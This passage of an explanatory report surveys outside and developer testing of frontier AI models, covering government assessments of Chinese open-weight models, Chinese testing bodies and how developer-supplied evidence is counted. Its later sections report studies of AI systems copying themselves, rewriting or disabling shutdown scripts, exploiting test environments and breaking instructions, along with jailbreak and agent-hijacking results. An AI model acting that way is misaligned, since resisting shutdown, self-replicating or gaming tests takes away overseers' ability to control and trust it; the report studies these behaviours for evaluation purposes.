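These rules would address several weaknesses in today's private contracts, especially control over publication. But the auditor checks whether a company has met its legal duties on its safety framework, and the summary of the law doesn't mention any duty to test a model. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had followed its framework and never independently check whether its models were dangerous.

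## Are open-weight models tested by outsiders more than closed ones?

Outsiders can test an open-weight model without an access agreement with its developer, so open-weight models get more published testing from people their developers did not choose. Closed American models get more testing before release, but much of it stays private. Outsiders usually test an open-weight model only after its release, when nobody can withdraw it.

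### What a download allows

Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model, test it for as long as they like and publish the results without asking. The developer can't limit the number of queries, change the version halfway through or keep the tester's questions. Testers can also train the model further or study its internal workings. A download gives most of the model access in AL3, the highest level on the scale that Charnock and colleagues proposed, but none of the developer's training data or internal reports.

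Licences tend to be permissive, though they can add conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 permits use, modification and distribution, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Some businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement.

Outsiders can also test the public version of a closed model without special permission, but only the developer can switch off its filters. Filters, monitoring and bans on abusive users all depend on controlling access to the model, as AISI points out, so an open-weight developer can't enforce them on every downloaded copy. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will still refuse them after a download, but someone with the weights can often undo that training easily.

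Testers therefore must decide which form of an open-weight model to test. CAISI ran its own copies of the Chinese models without adding filters, as many people who download them would. It warned that the developers' own services might give different results, especially in tests of safeguards.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared the model on Moonshot's own service with the official weights on another company's servers. One person could do this without owning the hardware. However, a filter and the model's step-by-step reasoning were both on in Moonshot's service and both off in the other setup, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the filter.

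### What holds outsiders back

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Even at half a byte each, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes, roughly the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. CAISI rented H200s and newer chips to run GLM-5.2, and used a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to customers. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check that neither the compression nor its own set-up had weakened the model.

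Ordinary testing can be much cheaper, because other companies host open-weight models and charge by use. Using developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a full attempt at its cyber range costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, well below the cost with Claude Opus 4.6. A university group could afford many attempts at $1.19 each.

Altering a model takes more money and skill. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make OpenAI's gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker had at least a million dollars for computing, specialist training software and the knowledge to collect suitable data, a combination few outside testers have.

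Even the government institutes made little use of their freedom to alter the models. CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals removed. AISI did not tune the open-weight models for its tests, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. The scores show what someone could do with the models as released, but an attacker who paid for further training might do better.

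Timing is a harder limit to overcome. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published it on 17 July. After a bad result, the developer of a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, defenders can prepare and the developer can change its next release, but nobody can recall the copies people already have.

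### CAISI's reports, from DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

CAISI published its first report on Chinese models in September 2025. The report compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself instead of using the company's service.

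The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models. The differences in security were larger. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In simulations, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or stole login details.

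CAISI next reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, and found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On the two hacking benchmarks, CVE-Bench and Cybench, Kimi scored 50.5% and 40.0%; GPT-5 scored 65.6% and 73.5%; and gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, scored 42.2% and 49.5%. Kimi was ahead of gpt-oss on one test and behind on the other, so the gap between Kimi and GPT-5 reflects the difference between open and closed models at least as much as the difference between Chinese and American ones.

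In May 2026 CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. This figure combines nine benchmarks in five areas: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI gives each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, a model with 400 more points has about ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. V4 Pro's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

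In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier. Both sets of results can be accurate, because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different tests. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on mathematics, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, and 46% to 79% on a set of abstract puzzles that the public can't see. V4 Pro's training data may have included answers to some public benchmarks, or the model may simply be worse at these kinds of task.

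For GLM-5.2, CAISI had no developer results to compare with its own in the areas that matter most for safety. Z.ai had reported nothing on hacking ability, resistance to agent hijacking or safeguards. CAISI used the settings Z.ai recommends and gave each model up to 300 messages per task on ExploitBench. These were the hacking results:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
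| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 was probably still the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of the ten exploit-writing tasks, which did not openly state a malicious purpose, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on it, and none worked.

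### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July 2026, before anyone could download the model. Moonshot had launched it online a week earlier and planned to release the weights a few days later. The institutes could run only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability relied on ExploitBench alone.

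On the cyber range "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole range in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it achieved full code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models averaged 20. K3's overall score was 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

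GLM-5.2 scored 24% in this comparison and 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. The model had not changed, so a difference of two or three points between reports probably means little. K3 leads GLM-5.2 by more than that, and the gap between K3 and the American models is far too large for such variation to explain.

Irregular later ran K3 on its own servers. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios, all of which GLM-5.2 had failed. K3 made progress on harder tasks that involve finding flaws in real software, but solved none. K3 therefore ranks above GLM-5.2 and below the best closed models on both tests. K3 also fully completed the government range once, which fits Irregular's finding that it can sometimes complete a long attack.

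### How many months behind?

AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. For most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. AISI's estimate isn't directly comparable with CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, because the two institutes were measuring different things.

| Model | What the test covers | Estimated gap | Who made the estimate |
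|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | About 2 months | CAISI, from DeepSeek's results |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five areas combined | About 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | "The Last Ones" | More than 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Several areas combined | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months | CAISI |
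| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Just under 7 months | AISI |

CAISI's eight-month figure covers five areas, most of them unrelated to hacking. AISI's range covers only hacking and mainly reflects GLM-5.2, which is newer than V4 Pro and better at hacking. Both institutes found GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released about four months before GLM-5.2.

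The upper end of AISI's estimate is less certain. On "The Last Ones", V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier for hacking even then. V4 Pro must therefore be more than seven months behind the frontier on that test. AISI gives cyber ranges like this one less weight because it has only a few of them.

A model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in April. By the time AISI published its comparison, even more capable models had appeared. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on "The Last Ones", followed by Claude Mythos 5. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight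 models would soon match the April advances.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, seems to have done so by September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that both GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier, could build complete cyber exploits on their own. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A gap of about five months is within AISI's range.

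Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Z.ai had no say in these tests, so they count as third-party evidence, but the researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in the comparison. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 could complete some multi-stage attacks and sometimes broke its instructions. That supports the finding on ability, although Irregular also works for Anthropic.

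The American institute CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking skills on 17 September, bringing its total number of model reports to at least eight.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, responded that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly linked it to a serious attack. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models, according to Blanco. The absence of a publicly linked attack counts against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time. Attackers who run their own copies also leave no record with the developer, so investigators might not know which model they used.

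### Developers that test their own open-weight models

OpenAI tested gpt-oss for misuse before releasing it in August 2025, and went further than the government institutes later did with Chinese models. It trained one version to stop refusing harmful requests, and others to be as capable as possible at biology or hacking. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to the company's "High" risk level, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

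OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in either biology or cyber. The altered model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of the company's four main biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more biology tests, which SecureBio worked on with OpenAI, the altered versions averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. On most of OpenAI's own biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss.

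Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open-weight models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated how much gpt-oss added to the risk. That error would have made OpenAI more cautious. But OpenAI wrote some of the tests, ran most of them, and set the threshold for a model it wanted to release. SecureBio's results are second-party evidence and cover only biology.

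In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from that training to limit misuse. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material included and 33.3% for the original K3.

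The cuts therefore removed only a small part of a very large increase in hacking ability. Someone with the weights might also be able to train some of the missing skill back in. OpenAI's experience with biology suggests that removing data has limited effects. It used about half as much biology data for gpt-oss as for o4-mini, yet the two models did about equally well on biology tests after similar extra training.

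Moonshot has since released the weights, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026). Outsiders began testing the model's safeguards within days. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model almost always refused direct requests for help with an attack, but that these refusals were easy to bypass. Neither the British nor the American institute appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro by early December, so the main public figures on its hacking ability are Moonshot's own.

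### Are American reports on Chinese models neutral?

There are good reasons to be suspicious of CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and CAISI has published no similar series on American ones. When CAISI released its DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". An agency whose political leaders want to hear that American models are better has a conflict of interest, much as a developer does when it tests its own model. Outsiders also can't check the questions in CAISI's private benchmarks.

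The censorship tests are especially open to dispute. CAISI's reports score models on agreement with the Chinese Communist Party but not with official American positions. Scores also vary widely with the language of the question. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, asked models hundreds of sensitive questions about China in several languages. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes the results as more complicated than people assume, because some Chinese models openly criticised the government.

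CAISI's capability tests are easier to defend. It committed to its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results. It reproduces some of the developers' scores to check its set-up, and it describes its methods in enough detail for others to repeat the public tests. It also reports results that favour Chinese companies. V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on a standard software engineering test, 56.2% to 42.6%.

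Other testers have reached similar conclusions. UK AISI's estimate of GLM-5.2's hacking skills matches CAISI's, although the two institutes work together closely. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 evaluation of safeguards in which Kimi K2.5 refused fewer dangerous requests than comparable Western models. Some of the researchers who ran it were connected with Anthropic's fellowship programme, so it isn't fully independent of American developers either.

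The individual scores therefore seem broadly reliable, more so than the political statements that accompany them. The selection of models is a bigger problem. Someone who read only the DeepSeek report would learn that American models responded to 8% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, but not that UK AISI's trends report, published less than three months later, described weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested.

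## Which Chinese institutions test for frontier AI risks?

Chinese organisations also test AI models for severe risks, and several include American models in their tests. The most detailed public reports come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing. Chinese developers have published much less about their own tests than the leading American companies have, although DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent all disclosed more in the autumn of 2026.

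### Ties to the state, universities and companies

| Institution | Ties | Part in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed; its director, Bowen Zhou, is also a professor at Tsinghua University | Reports on frontier risks across many models |
| Concordia AI | Independent social enterprise that works with Shanghai AI Laboratory and with developers | Risk-monitoring platform and commissioned tests |
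| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Research academy under the industry ministry | AI safety benchmark, with certificates for companies |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Network of existing institutions | Represents China abroad; no well-known tests of its own |
| Fudan University | Public university in Shanghai | Self-replication experiments |
| Tsinghua University | Public university in Beijing | Supplies many of the people who build and test models |
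| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Research institute with government support | FlagEval, a platform mainly for comparing general ability |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Shares researchers with the Chinese Academy of Sciences | ForesightSafety Bench |
| Fangcun AI | Core members come from Tsinghua | Tests of DeepSeek and Tencent models |

The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in early 2025, is the nearest Chinese equivalent to UK AISI. Unlike UK AISI, it brings together bodies such as Tsinghua and CAICT that do their own research, so a search for reports under the association's name would miss most of the relevant work.

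Tsinghua has links to both AI developers and testers. CAISI notes that Tsinghua researchers founded the developer Z.ai in 2019, under the name Zhipu AI. Fangcun, which tests developers' models, also grew out of the university. Developers and testers therefore often come from the same small community, as they do in California, though this is not evidence that any particular test is biased.

Testers also help shape government policy. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, guides the work of a standards committee called TC260. The committee drew on research institutes and companies to write its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September. The previous version's acknowledgements included leading research labs and the country's most influential government-linked technical organisations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). China Daily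 (2025) quotes Wang Yingchun, a Shanghai AI Laboratory researcher who praised the framework in a commentary on the regulator's website.

These documents give guidance on classifying and managing risks but do not report tests of particular models. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework's first version as a governance "toolbox" rather than a new law. The documents are easy to confuse with the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia and uses to grade its test results.

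### How Shanghai AI Laboratory grades risk

The laboratory's framework sets red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that a developer should strengthen its safety and security measures. A model that has crossed none of these lines is in the green zone.

Assessors decide which zone a model belongs in by considering its test scores, where people will use it, and who might misuse it. A model that can write working exploits may be less dangerous inside a monitored service than as a free download.

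Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) covers seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or AI research. Most models stayed in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models reached the yellow zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the lab could not rule it out for most models in biology and chemistry.

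The laboratory helped write the risk thresholds, chose the tests and decided which zone each model belonged in. It doesn't sell the commercial models it grades, so it lacks a developer's most direct conflict of interest. But the report includes no independent assessment of where the thresholds should be.

The latest version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) appears to be 1.5, dated 15 February 2026. It lists 13 tested models, all available by the end of January. Eight are Chinese, from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai, and five are Western, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Seven of the 13 are open-weight. DeepSeek is not on the list, although the accompanying text mentions it, probably as a leftover from the first version.

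Version 1.5 updates five of the seven areas and leaves out new work on biology, chemistry and collusion. Its main additions are:

- **Cyber offence.** The researchers added 17 scenarios to PACEbench, their own test of autonomous attacks, which now has 32 environments.
- **Persuasion.** They measured how far one model could shift another's opinions. Newer reasoning models were much better at this than earlier generations. A training method intended to make models harder to manipulate cut the shifts by up to 62%.
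- **Deception.** They trained models on data that contained a small share of flawed examples. A share of 1 to 5% was enough to make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects.
- **AI research.** They studied agents that save memories and build their own tools as they work. Such agents can pick up unsafe shortcuts, and reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection.
- **Self-replication.** They added a scenario in which the agent has limited resources and faces repeated threats of termination.

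The deception result is about what training can do to a model, so it is little evidence of how honest the released models are. It is still useful to developers, who often train on data they haven't fully checked. The persuasion result is limited because a method that changes a model's stated opinion may not work on a person.

The cyber findings probably understate what the best models could do at the time. Liu and colleagues describe a "distinct capability ceiling" on Cybench, the Stanford set of competition puzzles. Models solved easy and medium puzzles, failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering, and rarely recovered from a first mistake. CAISI had recently measured GPT-5 at 73.5% on the same benchmark. The Shanghai summary may rest partly on older models, or its test set-up may have elicited less of what the models could do.

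### Fudan's self-replication experiments

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University's School of Computer Science reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that agents built from two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, could copy themselves. The researchers gave each model an agent program that let it plan and run commands, and told it to replicate itself. They counted a trial as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. The Llama agent succeeded in 50% of trials and the Qwen agent in 90%. The agents could also use copying to avoid being shut down, or to produce a chain of further copies.

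A second paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), extended the experiment to 32 AI systems, 11 of which succeeded. More capable models generally did better. The researchers contrasted this with findings by OpenAI and Google DeepMind of minimal self-replication risk in o3-mini and Gemini, and said they had followed the same evaluation protocol.

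Critics usually object that this set-up leaves out most of the hard parts. The model's files were already on a computer that the agent could control, so to copy itself it mainly had to find the files, start a second program and fix errors. An AI trying to escape a company's servers would have to steal well-guarded weights, pay for computing power somewhere else and keep the copy running while people tried to stop it. UK AISI's RepliBench tests those steps separately. In its trends report, AISI found that several of the skills were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments.

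Anyone can download Llama and Qwen, so a copy made by an AI adds little to the copies people make every day. The finding is more relevant to closed models, but their weights would be harder for an agent to reach.

The experiments were still useful because they showed that fairly small models could complete a long chain of technical steps without help, at a time when developers were reporting very little risk. The problem was the term "red line". Seven months after the first paper, Shanghai AI Laboratory put most models in the green zone for self-replication and none past the red line, so the two groups were evidently using the term for very different thresholds. A reader who saw only the titles would think one of them had made a serious mistake.

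### Concordia's monitoring platform and its test for DeepSeek

Concordia's platform tracks how risks change over time. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduces the platform and its first report, for the third quarter of 2025. The platform covers models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia built it because developers' own assessments follow no common standard and one-off outside tests can't show a trend.

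The platform relies largely on public benchmarks. SOSBench tests whether models give hazardous scientific help, StrongREJECT tests their resistance to jailbreaks, and MASK tests their honesty. Public benchmarks make it easy to compare many models, but the platform also inherits their faults, including the chance that newer models have been trained on the questions.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November, is a much deeper study of one model. Concordia calls it a third-party evaluation, but by the definitions used here it is second-party because DeepSeek commissioned and paid for it. The terms were still unusually good, because the two sides agreed on the fee in advance and DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. OpenAI, by contrast, must approve what its outside testers publish about a model before release.

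The study compares the August version of V4 Pro with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tests V4 Pro with and without guardrails (protections added around the model). Concordia found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas tested. V4 Pro could help a person find and exploit software flaws, but could not by itself carry out a complete attack on a live target. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks.

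The safeguard results were less reassuring. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to V4 Pro, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without the guardrails.

In the shutdown tests, V4 Pro rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia warns that the model often recognised this kind of test, so the figures may not reflect how it behaves elsewhere. Concordia also noticed that the model tended to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, similar to what UK AISI noticed in American models.

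Concordia tested V4 Pro only through an online connection and did not examine its internal workings, even though the weights are public. The results therefore don't show how dangerous someone could make the model with further training. Concordia also published them more than three months after the release of the version they describe.

Concordia's other work creates a possible conflict of interest. In the same month, it published a risk framework with Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the comparison models. Three of the five people who wrote the DeepSeek study, Weibing Wang, Yuan Cheng and Brian Tse, also contributed to that framework. There is no sign that this affected the comparison, but a tester that partners with several developers has an interest in staying on good terms with each of them.

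### CAICT, Fangcun and the Beijing institute

CAICT has tested models regularly since it launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes the current round. Companies register their models, CAICT tests them in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises results. CAICT recruits companies through an industry alliance, which helps it reach many developers, but participation is voluntary.

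In July 2025 CAICT released results for 15 coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one as a "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. These ratings are not equivalent to Shanghai AI Laboratory's zones, because CAICT mainly assessed the models' security, not whether they could cause a catastrophe.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and CAICT's work covers both. The 2026 round includes smartphones and development platforms as well as coding models. In a joint test with Ant Group, a financial technology company, CAICT found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories of content. It also found that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content 200% more often under attack. CAICT did not name that model, so the result can alert the industry to the problem but can't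 help customers avoid it.

Fangcun names the models it tests. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes Fangcun's October report as an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, mostly of propensity, meaning whether an agent would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the agent disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, compared with 2% when its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

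The gap between those two figures suggests that the agent was mainly trying to finish its task and lacked a strong drive to survive. That is only partly comforting, because users won't always remember to give the instruction. The similarity to Concordia's 40% is probably a coincidence, since the two groups tested different models.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has taken the broadest approach. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides AI risk into 94 dimensions and tests more than 20 models. A list that long helps testers notice neglected risks, but they can't study each one as closely as Fudan studied self-replication.

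### Which tests are Chinese-made?

| Work | Chinese-made part | Western material | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, version 1.5 | PACEbench and other new scenarios | Cybench | Eight Chinese, five Western |
| Concordia's monitoring platform | Tracking and analysis | SOSBench, StrongREJECT, MASK | From 15 developers, Chinese and Western |
| Concordia's DeepSeek study | Overall design and interpretation | Some benchmarks, apparently including Anthropic's on agentic misalignment | Four Chinese models or versions, one American |
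| Fudan's experiments | Agent program and trials | Approach based on OpenAI's and Google's | One Chinese and one American, later 32 systems |
| CAICT, July 2025 | The benchmark | None reported | 15 Chinese |

Chinese testers often run Western models, and the tests they develop tend to be larger scenarios and agent tests rather than new question sets. PACEbench, for instance, is meant to show how an agent handles defensive countermeasures, which are absent from UK AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones".

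Reusing Western benchmarks makes results easier to compare across borders, but it also means that Chinese and American results can share the same flaw. For example, a model that recognises a well-known shutdown test will probably recognise it whether the tester is in Beijing or London. The Carnegie Endowment said that China's network of evaluation organisations was growing, but that the science of measurement was immature there and around the world.

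### What Chinese developers publish

Among Chinese sources, developers' own reports contain the least information about testing. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models in late 2025 or July 2026. Most of the public evidence on Alibaba's models comes from other organisations, such as CAICT, Fudan and Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Z.ai gave a fuller answer to the institute's 2025 survey and said it had worked with CAICT on "general safety issues". By its account, outside testers could use a version without trained refusals, make unlimited queries and publish after release without asking permission. Those terms are more generous than most American developers offer. Z.ai also described outside evaluations of situational awareness, scheming and cyber offence, all finished before it used the model widely inside the company. It is unclear whether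 CAICT also did this work. The results do not seem to be public, so readers have only Z.ai's account of them.

Z.ai has since helped to write public guidance on the subject. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by Concordia and Z.ai, argues that developers of open-weight models should set more conservative thresholds in their pre-release tests, because nobody can take the weights back. It leaves out loss of control on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes that risk worse. The framework contains no test results, and Z.ai reported nothing on hacking ability when it released GLM-5.2 earlier in 2026. Z.ai's next release will better show whether the guidance has changed its practice.

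Moonshot has been more specific about hacking, an ability it tried to limit in Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Reuters reporting, Moonshot removed cyber material from both the training text and the environments in which the model practised tasks. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber capabilities.

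A model just behind the best existing one would meet that aim, even if its release gave those skills to many more people. But the company deserves credit for publishing the unfiltered model's score on its internal hacking test, because without that score nobody could tell how little the filtering had removed.

The government may have influenced the decision. A week earlier, according to the same article, China had proposed export controls that would ban the export of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict tools that find software flaws automatically. It is unclear whether Moonshot was responding to the proposal.

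Tencent took a similar step in November. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that the company filtered exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing out of the training data for its Hy4 model. Defenders use those skills too, so the filter also limits Hy4's usefulness for defense. Tencent (2026) promised to release system cards along with the weights. Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026) reports that Tencent also had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun, test Hy4 before release. Concordia's study for DeepSeek came later the same month, so outside testing may be becoming more common among Chinese developers.

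### What English-language readers may be missing

Some of this work is public but hard to find without reading Chinese. CAICT described many of its earlier tests in a 40-page Chinese report, which ChinAI translated into English. In July 2026, a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai released five pieces of AI safety research on subjects including technical tools, risk grading and emergency plans. Wang and Gao (2026) reported on the event for the state broadcaster in *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* ("Several AI safety governance results released in Shanghai").

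Other results may not have been published in any language. Companies can give test results to CAICT or a ministry without putting them in a model card, and Moonshot's scores show that at least one developer has a private hacking test. A Western index that finds no mention of testing has therefore measured only what the company disclosed, and the company may have done more. American companies may also test more than they disclose, but they face more pressure to publish in English.

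Chinese rules may also encourage private reporting. ChinAI summarises an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing who studies AI governance. According to Zhang, China's regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government".

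## What share of the published evidence comes from developers?

Developers supply anywhere from less than 1% to nearly all of the published evidence, depending on what one counts. They ran all 13 of the biology and chemistry benchmarks in the three system cards from spring 2025, but outsiders run almost all the tests on public leaderboards. No published study appears to have sorted dangerous-capability results across the field by who ran them, so any overall figure must rely on studies of related subjects and a few small counts.

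### How the same evidence gives different shares

An invented example shows the problem. Suppose that the public record consists of four documents about AI models, including a closed model called Alder and an open-weight one called Birch:

- Alder's system card has 20 results from its developer's own tests and four from a firm the developer paid.
- Birch's system card has six results, all from its developer.
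- A government report on Birch has ten results.
- A university leaderboard has results for 20 models, including Alder and Birch, on three public tests. That makes 60 results.

The documents contain 100 results from 25 different tests, and developers wrote five of those tests.

| Unit of counting (invented figures) | Developers' share |
|---|---|
| All results | 26 of 100 (26%) |
| All results, with the paid firm on the developers' side | 30 of 100 (30%) |
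| Results without the leaderboard | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Results without the leaderboard, with the paid firm on the developers' side | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Documents | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Tests, by author | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Models with a result from their own developer | 2 of 20 (10%) |

All of these figures are correct, so a company that wanted to look well scrutinised could quote 10% and a critic could quote 75%. Including or excluding the leaderboard changes the share most, and whether to count it depends on whether its three tests relate to danger.

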